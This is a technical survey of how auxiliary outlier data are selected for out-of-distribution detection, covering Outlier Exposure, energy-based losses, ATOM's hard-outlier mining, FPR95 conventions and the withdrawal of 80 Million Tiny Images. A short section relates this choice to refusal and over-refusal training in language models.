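# Selecting auxiliary outlier data for out-of-distribution detection and refusal training

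## The task, the training loss and the measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine learning model's training data. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, so it has to divide its probability among them even when the input belongs to none. Neural networks often put nearly all of the probability on one class in such cases, which is why OOD detection is needed. One remedy is to include examples from outside the task in training and penalise confident answers on them. The web has huge numbers of such examples, and they need no labels, but a training run uses only a small part of them, so a developer has to choose which to include. Developers of language models face a related choice when they teach a model to refuse harmful requests and must decide which harmless requests to include alongside them.

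### Inputs, scores and thresholds

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fox. The classifier should reject the picture, but it may well label the fox a dog with high confidence because the two look somewhat alike. For a language example, *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) uses user queries that cover 150 intents, or purposes, in ten domains. An assistant built for those intents will also receive queries with other purposes, and it should recognise that they are outside its set instead of assigning each one to the nearest intent.

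The cats and dogs, and the queries that express one of the 150 intents, are in-distribution (ID) data, the kind of input the model should handle. OOD data are other kinds of input that the model meets at test time and should reject. Tamang and colleagues use "OOD" more broadly, for any departure from the training distribution. In their example, the training picture shows a dog on grass and the test picture shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. "Dog" is still the correct label, so a detector should not reject the test picture.

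*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an anomaly as a point $x$ where the probability density of normal data, $p^+(x)$, is at or below some small value. Nobody knows this density for photographs or sentences, so a detector computes a substitute, the OOD score $S(x)$, which is higher when the input looks less familiar. The detector rejects $x$ when $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Developers usually set $\tau$ using only ID data, so that the detector accepts a fixed share of that data, often 95%.

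The simplest score for a classifier is its highest class probability with a minus sign in front. A fox that gets 98% "dog" scores −0.98; a fox that gets 55% "dog" scores −0.55, which is higher and so more suspicious. The inputs whose score equals $\tau$ exactly form the detector boundary. This is a different thing from the boundary between cat and dog, where both classes get 50%, although the two are related here: inputs on the cat–dog boundary receive the highest possible score, so the detector treats a real but ambiguous cat much like a fox. (What it means for an input to lie "near" such a boundary is less obvious than a drawing in two dimensions suggests.)

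Auxiliary outliers are training examples that stand in for the unknown OOD data, and the outlier pool is the large unlabelled collection they come from. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced the standard method, Outlier Exposure, in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They assume that the developer does not know which OOD inputs will turn up. The difficulty, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) describe it in *ATOM*, a method that trains on selected hard outliers, is that auxiliary outliers and test-time OOD data follow different distributions, and only the first is available for training. Labelled anomalies do not remove this difficulty because, as Ruff and colleagues observe, they usually cover only some of the ways an input can be abnormal.

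The size of the pool is also a practical reason to select. Much of the image work draws on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures 32 pixels square, and Hendrycks and colleagues often used only about 1% of it. The training settings explain a figure of about that size. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took the same approach with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They went through the set ten times in batches of 128, with 256 outliers added to each batch. That makes about 391 batches per pass and roughly a million outliers in all, a little over 1% of the pool.

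A developer can fill those million places at random. The main alternative is boundary-near selection, which means choosing outliers that have an OOD score close to the threshold or that the detector wrongly accepts. Either way, the pool may contain ID examples, a problem known as contamination. A pool of web pictures very likely includes cats and dogs, and training on them as outliers makes the classifier less confident in its correct answers.

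### Three ways to train on outliers

A classifier with $K$ classes computes a real number $f_k(x)$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Ordinary training minimises $-\log p_y(x)$ on ID examples $x$ with correct class $y$. Training with outliers adds another term, weighted by $\lambda$, to this loss.

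**Uniform target.** Hendrycks and colleagues penalise an outlier by the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and the uniform distribution, which gives every class $1/K$:

$$L_{\text{uniform}}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x)$$

Suppose a fox is an auxiliary outlier for the cat-and-dog classifier. If the classifier gives 98% dog and 2% cat, the loss (with natural logarithms) is $-\tfrac12(\log 0.98 + \log 0.02) \approx 1.97$. If it gives 55% and 45%, the loss is about 0.698, barely above the minimum of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ at 50% each. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_k(x) - 1/K$. For "dog" this is 0.48 in the confident case and 0.05 in the unsure one, so the gradient at the logits is almost ten times as large in the confident case.

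The same loss works for a language model, whose classes are the words or characters in its vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard text corpus, then fine-tuned them towards uniform predictions on WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for their text classifiers.

**Reject class.** A developer can instead add an output numbered $K+1$ that means "none of these" and train on outliers as if that were their correct label:

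$$L_{\text{reject}}(x) = -\log p_{K+1}(x)$$

Here the softmax runs over all $K+1$ outputs, and $p_{K+1}(x)$ is the OOD score. An outlier with a reject probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, and one with 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this version and found it less competitive than the uniform target, but Chen and colleagues built their method on it. A comparison between the two papers therefore reflects differences in both loss and selection.

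**Energy margin.** Liu and colleagues score inputs by a quantity they call energy, computed from the logits before the softmax (here with their temperature parameter at its usual value of 1):

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Low energy means the input is familiar. Energy retains information that the softmax discards. Logits of 5 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 10 and 6, about 98% and 2%, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. The energies of the two pairs are about −5.02 and −10.02. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number got nearly identical softmax confidences, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

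Their training loss pushes ID energies below one margin, $m_{\text{in}}$, and outlier energies above another, $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

For CIFAR-10 the best margins were −23 for ID data and −5 for outliers, with $\lambda$ at 0.1. An outlier with an energy of −7.11 has a penalty of $2.11^2 \approx 4.5$, and one with an energy of −3 has no penalty. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* uses a simpler loss for user queries, with a single margin on the difference between ID and OOD energy. Liu and colleagues tried a single-margin loss on images but preferred two margins, because with one margin the difference could stabilize while the energies themselves kept drifting.

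Under all three losses, an outlier that the model already handles well has little influence on training, and under the energy loss it has none once it passes the margin. The basic reason for selecting outliers is that a random draw can consist mostly of ones that no longer change the model. But selecting for high loss will tend to pick up contamination as well. A photograph of an ordinary dog included in the outlier pool by mistake will also get 98% "dog" and affect training as strongly as the fox, but in the wrong direction.

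### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector in use needs one, so papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Papers differ on whether OOD or ID inputs count as "positive", which changes what FPR95 means.

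Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class. They set the threshold where the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs, then measure the share of ID inputs it falsely flags. For most of their text experiments, they use 90% instead and report FPR90. Chen and colleagues set the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then measure the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Liu and colleagues do the same. The two measures have nearly the same name, and lower is better for both.

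Suppose a detector scores 20 ID inputs and 20 OOD inputs as follows.

| OOD score | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 18 |

To catch 19 of the 20 OOD inputs (95%), the detector must reject everything that scores 0.3 or more. That also rejects ten of the 20 ID inputs, so FPR95 as defined in the Outlier Exposure paper is 50%. To accept 19 of the 20 ID inputs, the detector must accept everything that scores up to 0.4. That includes two OOD inputs, so FPR95 as defined in the ATOM paper is 10%. The AUROC is 95% because the OOD input has the higher score in 380 of the 400 possible pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The Outlier Exposure figure is not always the larger one, since swapping the two columns and reversing the order of the scores changes the rates to 10% and 50% and leaves the AUROC at 95%.

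Published figures show a gap of this kind. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of house numbers, using a score based on the highest class probability and no outlier training, Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 28.8% and Liu and colleagues report 48.49%. The AUROCs are almost identical, at 91.8% and 91.89%, and both papers give the classifier a test error of 5.16%. The difference in convention probably explains most of the gap, though neither paper makes the comparison. No fixed factor converts one paper's FPR95s to the other's, since after Outlier Exposure they are 4.8% and 4.36%.

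The ATOM paper's convention is closer to practice, because a developer has ID data and can set a threshold that accepts 95% of it. Setting a threshold that catches 95% of the outliers requires a sample of those outliers, which the developer is assumed not to know in advance. The false-alarm rate still matters to anyone who would rather reject too many inputs than miss an outlier.

### Keeping the test outliers out of the pool

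All these measures are valid only if the model has not trained on the outliers used to test it. Otherwise, a detector can score well by learning the peculiarities of the test datasets, and its score doesn't indicate how well it will detect new kinds of outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues guard against this by deleting from 80 Million Tiny Images every picture that also appears in CIFAR-10 or the related 100-class dataset, CIFAR-100. This removes the most obvious contamination. It also keeps test outliers out of training, because CIFAR-100 is one of the test sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier. But the deletion only removes individual pictures, so other photographs of the same kinds of things can stay in the pool.

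Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) set a stricter rule in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their benchmark covers 158 time-series datasets, such as heart recordings, motion data and audio. Each dataset serves in turn as the ID data, while the others supply the outliers. Datasets of the same type as the ID data count as near-OOD and the rest as far-OOD. If the test uses near-OOD data, the auxiliary outliers must come from the far-OOD group, and vice versa. For example, a model whose ID data is one set of heart recordings may train on motion and audio data as outliers if it is then tested on other heart recordings.

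This rule excludes whole types of data as well as individual examples. The authors warn that overlap would inflate AUROC and make results from different studies impossible to compare. They also say the original Outlier Exposure permitted overlap, but the 2018 paper specifies a disjoint set. Under the strict rule, the near-OOD group is often much smaller, so models evaluated on the far-OOD test have fewer and less varied outliers to learn from.

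Test outliers can also leak in through tuning, and a selection rule tuned on them would look better than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some earlier methods tuned their settings separately for each test distribution, and they chose their own settings on other anomalies, including noise and ID images cut into 16 shuffled patches. Chen and colleagues used a validation set separate from the test data to choose the setting that controls how hard their outliers are.

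### Refusal, over-refusal and abstention

Refusal training fine-tunes a language model to decline certain requests, usually because an answer could help someone do harm. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model over-refuses if it won't explain how to kill a computer process. Abstention is declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge, such as when someone asks for the birthday of a person its training text never mentioned.

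All of these separate inputs to answer from inputs to decline, and the developer has to pick examples of both. Over-refusal corresponds to a detector falsely flagging an ID input, and compliance with a harmful request corresponds to a detector accepting an OOD input.

OOD detection, refusal and abstention differ in which property of an input should lead the model to reject it. OOD detection rejects unfamiliar inputs, but a harmful request may be familiar. A score that measures only familiarity could accept a question about making a well-known poison, because the question is short and grammatical and the training text covers its subject at length. The same score could reject a harmless question about an obscure board game because almost nothing in that text resembles it. Abstention is closer to OOD detection, since models often lack the knowledge to answer unfamiliar questions, but a question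 with an ordinary form can still ask for a fact that the model never learned.

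## Outlier Exposure (2018) with randomly drawn web data

In Outlier Exposure, the only choice made about the outliers is which pool to draw them from. Hendrycks and colleagues drew images or sentences at random from a large collection and fine-tuned a classifier on them with the uniform target. The 2018 results were evidence against the earlier assumption that this kind of training needed synthetic outliers, or real ones carefully picked for their closeness to the ID data. Later selection methods use these results as a baseline. The paper also reports several smaller experiments on which outliers work best, most of them in only a sentence or two.

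### Set-up and main results

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier for 100 passes through the training set, then for ten more with random pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers. Those pictures are too low in resolution for classifiers of larger photographs, so for Tiny ImageNet (200 object classes) and Places365 (365 scene types), they took outliers from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 categories.

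The text classifiers sorted newsgroup posts by topic (20 Newsgroups), questions by type (TREC) and film reviews by sentiment (SST). They were small recurrent networks, trained for five epochs without outliers and then two with them. The outliers were single sentences from WikiText-2 that passed a simple quality filter.

The table shows the share of ID inputs that each detector wrongly rejects at the threshold where it catches 95% of the outliers, or 90% for text. The OOD score is the negative of the highest class probability.

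| Classifier | Measure | Before (%) | After Outlier Exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | FPR95 | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 | FPR95 | 63.5 | 28.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | FPR90 | 42.4 | 4.9 |
| TREC | FPR90 | 43.5 | 0.8 |
| SST | FPR90 | 74.9 | 27.3 |

To catch 95% of outliers with the original CIFAR-10 classifier, a developer would have to reject about a third of the valid pictures, a share known as the FPR95. Fine-tuning with outliers reduced the FPR95 to less than 10%, while the classifier's error rate rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start worked better still, with an FPR95 of 6.15% and an error rate of 4.26%, but it took more time and sometimes more memory.

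These averages include some easy tests. Three of the eight test sets for the CIFAR classifiers consist of random noise or computer-generated blobs, and the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 below 1% on each of them. On the other five sets, its average FPR95 fell from 40.3% to 14.9%.

The training outliers didn't have to resemble the test outliers. Using random web pictures as training outliers made a house-number classifier better at rejecting icons and emojis, lowering its FPR95 from 11.4% to 0.3%. Random outliers could also correct a score that ranked inputs in the wrong order. PixelCNN++, a network that estimates the probability of a picture directly, gave photographs of house numbers a higher probability than the CIFAR-10 pictures it had trained on. Its AUROC was 15.8%, far worse than guessing, and Outlier Exposure raised it to 75.8%.

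Random outliers helped much less when the test outliers were close to the ID data:

| Classifier | Test outliers | FPR95 before (%) | FPR95 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 28.8 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5 | 28.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9 | 62.1 |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 87.3 | 87.5 |

In the last row, a scene classifier had to reject scenes from categories outside its list, and exposure to random images made no difference. Boundary-near selection is meant to fix this, but it can do so only if the pool contains unfamiliar scenes.

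### Diversity and size

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect of diversity with AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of rejected inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector rejects. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are. These tests had one outlier for every five ID inputs, so a detector guessing at random would score about 17%.

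Outlier Exposure (2018) used pictures from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers to train a CIFAR-10 classifier. The average AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, so adding classes beyond 30 barely helped. In the main experiments, the CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUPR of 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with random web pictures. The averages from the two sets of experiments may not cover the same test sets, because CIFAR-100 was no longer a fair test once its classes were used in training.

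The authors conclude that diversity matters and not just size, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so 30 classes would supply three times as many pictures as ten unless the authors held the total fixed, and they don't say whether they did. The levelling off is easier to interpret, because beyond 30 classes neither more pictures nor more classes of this sort made much difference.

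They also tried the reverse pairing and found that using 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier. This result bears on the question of nearness because the two datasets have related content (CIFAR-10 has trucks, CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks). The authors attribute the result to the pictures' lack of variety, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ten CIFAR-100 classes were apparently enough to help a CIFAR-10 classifier a great deal.

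An earlier experiment shows the effect of a narrow set of outliers more clearly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about photographs of house numbers. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, the share of house numbers it rejected rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the share of scene photographs fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. When they swapped the datasets and trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers, it rejected nearly everything that wasn't a house number, including kinds of picture it had never seen. The ten classes of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 are varied enough for a classifier to learn what isn't a house number, but it can learn little from house numbers about the many other photographs that aren't in CIFAR-10.

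The number of pictures mattered less. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 did almost as well as the roughly 800,000 they often used. The exact source was not critical either, since replacing WikiText-2 with books from Project Gutenberg only changed the AUROC of the film-review classifier from 89.3% to 90.1%. The result for pictures suggests that a selection method can gain little by finding more outliers of the usual sort and would have to find ones that a random sample mostly misses. Because every sample was random, the experiment doesn't show whether 50,000 pictures near the boundary would have done better.

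### Closeness and superficial cues

In the text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved significantly when they processed the outliers to be closer to the in-distribution data. Without this step, they suggest, the network may lower its training loss by using an easy cue to separate the two sets, without learning anything about content. For a character-level language model, they converted WikiText-2 to lower case and removed every character that doesn't occur in the Penn Treebank. If they had kept the capitals, the model could have learned to give uncertain predictions only when a capital appeared, which would not help it detect unfamiliar text in lower case.

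This is closeness in format, because lower-casing a sentence about geology doesn't bring its subject any nearer to financial news. The result supports removing accidental differences between the pool and the ID data, which a developer can do without computing any OOD score. It doesn't show that the best outliers are the ones nearest the detector boundary. The paper also gives no figures for this result.

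An outlier can be close to the ID data and still be a poor training example. Outlier Exposure reports that a classifier trained on outliers made by adding noise to images, including ID images, learned to recognise the noise but got no better at detecting new outliers. A slightly noisy image of a cat is very close to the original pixel by pixel, but the classifier can identify it as an outlier from the noise alone.

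Later researchers describe the same problem on a larger scale. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that auxiliary outliers usually come from a different dataset than the ID data, so a detector tends to overfit to the shift between the datasets. For example, it might learn how one dataset's images were cropped or compressed instead of what they contain. A high score on test outliers from a third dataset could then partly reflect such differences.

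One of the 2018 experiments resembles boundary-near selection. Hendrycks and colleagues used Online Hard Example Mining to give difficult outliers more weight in training. This improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise and other inputs without realistic local detail. They concluded that hard or close outliers don't necessarily teach a detector everything it needs to recognise other kinds.

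This experiment changed the weight of outliers but did not search the pool for harder ones, so it doesn't show how much selection could change the results. The paper again gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether the gain outweighed the loss. But the direction of the effect is plausible, because training that concentrates on outliers resembling valid photographs gives the classifier less practice with inputs that look nothing like a photograph. A developer who expects camera faults might prefer the random draw, while one who expects unfamiliar animals might prefer the hard examples.

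### Outliers generated near the boundary

Instead of searching a pool for outliers near the ID data, one can generate them. Lee and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator $G$, which turns random numbers $z$ into pictures, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a picture is real. Normally the generator learns to make pictures that pass for training data. Lee and colleagues added a term to make it produce pictures at the edge of the ID data. Their generator minimises the average over $z$ of

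$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(G(z))\big) + \log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's probabilities, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution and $\beta$ is a weight. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. The first term pushes the generated pictures away from anything the classifier recognises with confidence, and the second pulls them towards the ID data. The classifier trains alongside the GAN and learns to give near-uniform probabilities for the GAN's pictures.

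Lee and colleagues motivated the method with a two-dimensional example. They trained a small network to separate two clusters of points, with 100 further points as outliers. When the outliers were spread over a square 100 units wide, the network stayed overconfident in the area around the clusters. When the outliers came from a square 40 units wide, the network was confident only at the clusters and unsure in the rest of the larger square. The smaller square has 16% of the area, so the outliers were about six times as dense around the clusters. Lee and colleagues expected that enough outliers from the larger square would have the same effect. In this example, then, training needs fewer outliers when they are close to the clusters.

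Training with their GAN raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's rejection rate for scene photographs from 14.0% to 39.1%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID pictures. Training on real house numbers had lowered that rate. Hendrycks and colleagues then compared the GAN with a varied set of real pictures. They trained one classifier normally and another alongside the GAN, then fine-tuned the second with Outlier Exposure. FPR95 is again the share of ID pictures falsely rejected.

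| Classifier | Training | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | AUPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 32.3 | 88.1 | 51.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | With GAN | 37.3 | 89.6 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | With GAN, then Outlier Exposure | 11.8 | 97.2 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Normal | 66.6 | 67.2 | 27.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | With GAN | 66.2 | 69.3 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | With GAN, then Outlier Exposure | 49.0 | 77.9 | 44.7 |

For CIFAR-10, the GAN improved AUROC and AUPR but made FPR95 worse. Real images gave much better results on all three measures. The comparison puts the GAN at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues had tuned their method separately for each kind of test outlier, while Hendrycks and colleagues used its default settings for all of them. Using the same settings for every kind is the fairer test if the developer doesn't know what outliers to expect.

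It is still a weak test of nearness, because the generated pictures differed from the web pictures in other ways besides distance from the boundary. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argue in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* that the GAN's pictures lack diversity and leave much of the edge of the ID data uncovered. They generated outliers in two other ways, by changing ID pictures along directions in which the data hardly vary and by sampling from the sparse outer regions of a model of the data. With handwritten digits as ID data and handwritten letters as test outliers, their AUROC was 99.6%, against 93.0% for the GAN method. However, they used a reject class instead of a uniform target, so the gain doesn't come from better coverage alone, and digits are far simpler than photographs.

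The GAN's loss also differs from boundary-near selection in which pictures it rewards. Its KL term is the uniform-target loss minus a constant, so it is large for a generated picture that the classifier labels 98% dog and almost zero for one labelled 55%. The generator is therefore trained to produce pictures the classifier is unsure about, which have little effect on the classifier's training. A method that searches for wrongly accepted outliers would select the 98% picture instead. The GAN's poor results are thus evidence against one way of *making* outliers near the boundary, but they don't show whether real outliers with similar scores would help.

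### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Researchers can no longer get the main image pool from its creators, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman. They built it by automatically searching the web for nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found that the pool's categories included racist slurs and that nobody had ever audited it. They also noted that it contained tens of millions of pictures of people who had not consented.

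The creators withdrew the dataset in a letter published on 29 June 2020, according to Fox News. In their statement, reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. They explained that the images were too numerous and too small for even manual inspection to guarantee the removal of all offensive ones. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) uses this as an example of the limits of big data, since a small number of bad examples can cancel the advantage of size. Contamination is hard to remove for the same reason, because nobody can check 80 million tiny images for cats and dogs.

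The *Outlier Exposure* code repository by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offers a replacement called 300K Random Images. This subset of about 300,000 pictures excludes those with divisive metadata and those that belong to classes in CIFAR or in two scene datasets, Places and LSUN. It should have less contamination than the 2018 pool because whole classes were removed, not just individual CIFAR pictures. However, it also lacks kinds of pictures that some of the test sets contain, so results with it are not strictly comparable to the original ones. The *Outlier Exposure* example in the software library pytorch-ood uses this subset for CIFAR-10.

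Other researchers have moved to different pools, which may differ from the original in more than size. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the original outliers had much the same origin and format as the ID data. Pictures from another dataset are more likely to differ from the ID data in superficial ways. For text, *AP-OOD* (2026) names C4, a large collection of web text, as a typical pool, but adds that large and varied pools are not always available. For example, a company can easily record working machines, but recordings of defective ones are scarce.

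### Outlier Exposure as a baseline in 2026

Outlier Exposure remains a standard point of comparison. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare it with their own method, RecOE, which changes how the classifier trains on outliers and leaves the choice of outliers alone. RecOE works on the features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its logits. It learns one low-dimensional subspace that captures most of the variation among ID features and another that does the same for outliers. For a centred feature vector $z$ and a subspace with orthonormal basis $U$, the part that the subspace fails to capture is

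$$E(z) = \lVert z - UU^{\top}z \rVert^2$$

The OOD score is the difference between an input's error under the ID subspace and its error under the outlier subspace. An input looks unfamiliar if the first error is large and the second is small. During training, the network also learns to make the outlier subspace fit ID inputs poorly and the ID subspace fit outliers poorly.

The outliers came from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from ImageNet-21K-P, a large set of ImageNet pictures, for the 1,000-class ImageNet-1K classifier. The comparison below includes POEM, which looks for outliers near the boundary; DivOE, which alters outliers to make them more varied; and Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers. FPR95 here is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, the reverse of the 2018 paper's definition.

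| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 (%) | ImageNet-1K FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, no outliers | 52.21 | 75.23 |
| Mahalanobis++, no outliers | 19.56 | 49.54 |
| Outlier Exposure | 13.76 | 61.94 |
| POEM | 17.81 | 67.81 |
| DivOE | 11.66 | 60.12 |
| RecOE | 4.36 | 36.32 |

On CIFAR-10, random outliers with the 2018 loss still do better than POEM and nearly as well as DivOE. This isn't conclusive evidence against selecting outliers near the boundary. Tiny ImageNet has only 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes, so a selection method has much less to choose from than it would in a web collection. Shen and colleagues also took most of the older CIFAR-10 results from the DivOE paper instead of rerunning the methods. Still, RecOE's large lead indicates that how a network trains on outliers can matter more than which outliers it trains on.

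The CIFAR-10 average for Outlier Exposure combines results that vary widely between test sets. The detector accepted none of the outliers from two test sets of shrunken photographs, but it accepted 44.86% of those from Places365, compared with 8.27% for RecOE. The perfect scores may be due to traces left by shrinking that also occur in the training outliers, though Shen and colleagues didn't test this.

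Outlier Exposure is weaker on ImageNet-1K, where Mahalanobis++ beats it without using any outliers. This fits an earlier remark in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* that the inventors of Outlier Exposure couldn't get it to work on ImageNet-1K with 224×224-pixel images. Shen and colleagues did improve somewhat on the plain classifier, from 75.23% to 61.94%. But classification accuracy also rose, from 68.72% to 75.90%, so part of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than the outliers.

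In a harder experiment, Shen and colleagues drew both the ID data and the outliers from ImageNet-1K, using 100 classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers, so the network couldn't rely on differences between datasets to separate the two during training. RecOE had a better FPR95 than Outlier Exposure (63.57% versus 69.17%) but a worse AUROC (80.78% versus 85.78%), meaning it accepted fewer outliers at the chosen threshold but ranked inputs less well overall. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that RecOE doesn't depend solely on a diverse pool. The evidence is weak, because 800 classes are still fairly diverse and they report no result for the same 100 classes without outliers.

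## ATOM, which trains on the outliers its detector finds hard

Random outliers become less useful as training goes on. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a reject class, using random web pictures as outliers, and scored 400,000 pictures from the pool after 30 of the 100 passes through the data. Most already had a reject probability close to 1, so the classifier could learn very little from more pictures like them. Their method, ATOM (Adversarial Training with informative Outlier Mining), uses the classifier's own scores to search the pool for harder outliers for each pass, which they call "mining". A separate step, the "adversarial training", alters some of the outliers to make them harder still.

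### The selection rule

The OOD score in ATOM is the probability of the reject class. Training repeats these steps for every epoch, or pass through the ID data:

1. Draw $N$ outliers at random from the pool.
2. Score them with the current classifier.
3. Sort them from the lowest OOD score to the highest, so that the ones the classifier finds most familiar come first.
4. Skip the first $qN$.
5. Train for one epoch on the ID data and the next $n$ outliers.

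For the two CIFAR datasets, ATOM samples $N = 400{,}000$ outliers and trains on $n = 100{,}000$ of them. With $q = 0.125$, it skips the 50,000 hardest and trains on ranks 50,001 to 150,000. With $q = 0$, it trains on the 100,000 hardest. The largest possible $q$ is 0.75, which selects the easiest quarter of the sample, ranks 300,001 to 400,000.

Because the classifier changes during training, an outlier that is hard in the fifth epoch may be easy by the fiftieth, and ATOM will then stop selecting it. Over 100 epochs, ATOM scores 40 million candidates and trains on 10 million, counting repeats. Chen and colleagues gave their Outlier Exposure baseline the same number of outliers per epoch, so ATOM's advantage over it doesn't come from training on more outliers.

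The ATOM paper describes the selected outliers as ones the detector is uncertain about, but ATOM selects them by rank, not by the score itself. Suppose the classifier gives 95% of the sample a reject probability above 0.99. The other 20,000 pictures are all skipped, because $q = 0.125$ excludes the 12.5% of the sample with the lowest reject probabilities. ATOM therefore selects outliers that are hard compared with the rest of the pool, and these lie near the detector boundary only if the pool has enough pictures there.

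### Why ATOM skips the hardest outliers

The pictures with the lowest OOD scores are the ones the classifier most confidently assigns to an ID class, and some of them do belong to that class. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues deleted the CIFAR pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, but they note that a small fraction of the remaining pictures may still be ID.

Mining can make ID pictures a larger share of the training outliers than they are of the pool. Suppose 1% of the pool is ID, and a sample of 400,000 includes 4,000 ID pictures. A random choice of 100,000 from that sample would include about 1,000 of them. If the classifier works well, all 4,000 have low OOD scores, and ATOM with $q = 0$ selects them all. They make up 4% of the training outliers instead of 1%, and the classifier learns to reject pictures it should accept. With $q = 0.125$, nearly all of them fall in the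 part that ATOM skips.

The table shows the effect of $q$ on unaltered test images. The error is FPR95, which the ATOM paper defines as the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. Each figure is an average over six test sets. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, is used here as ID data.

| $q$ | SVHN (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
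| 0 | 0.07 | 2.24 | 44.38 |
| 0.125 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 26.91 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 2.34 | 32.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 4.03 | 32.30 |
| 0.75 | 2.91 | 5.35 | 38.56 |

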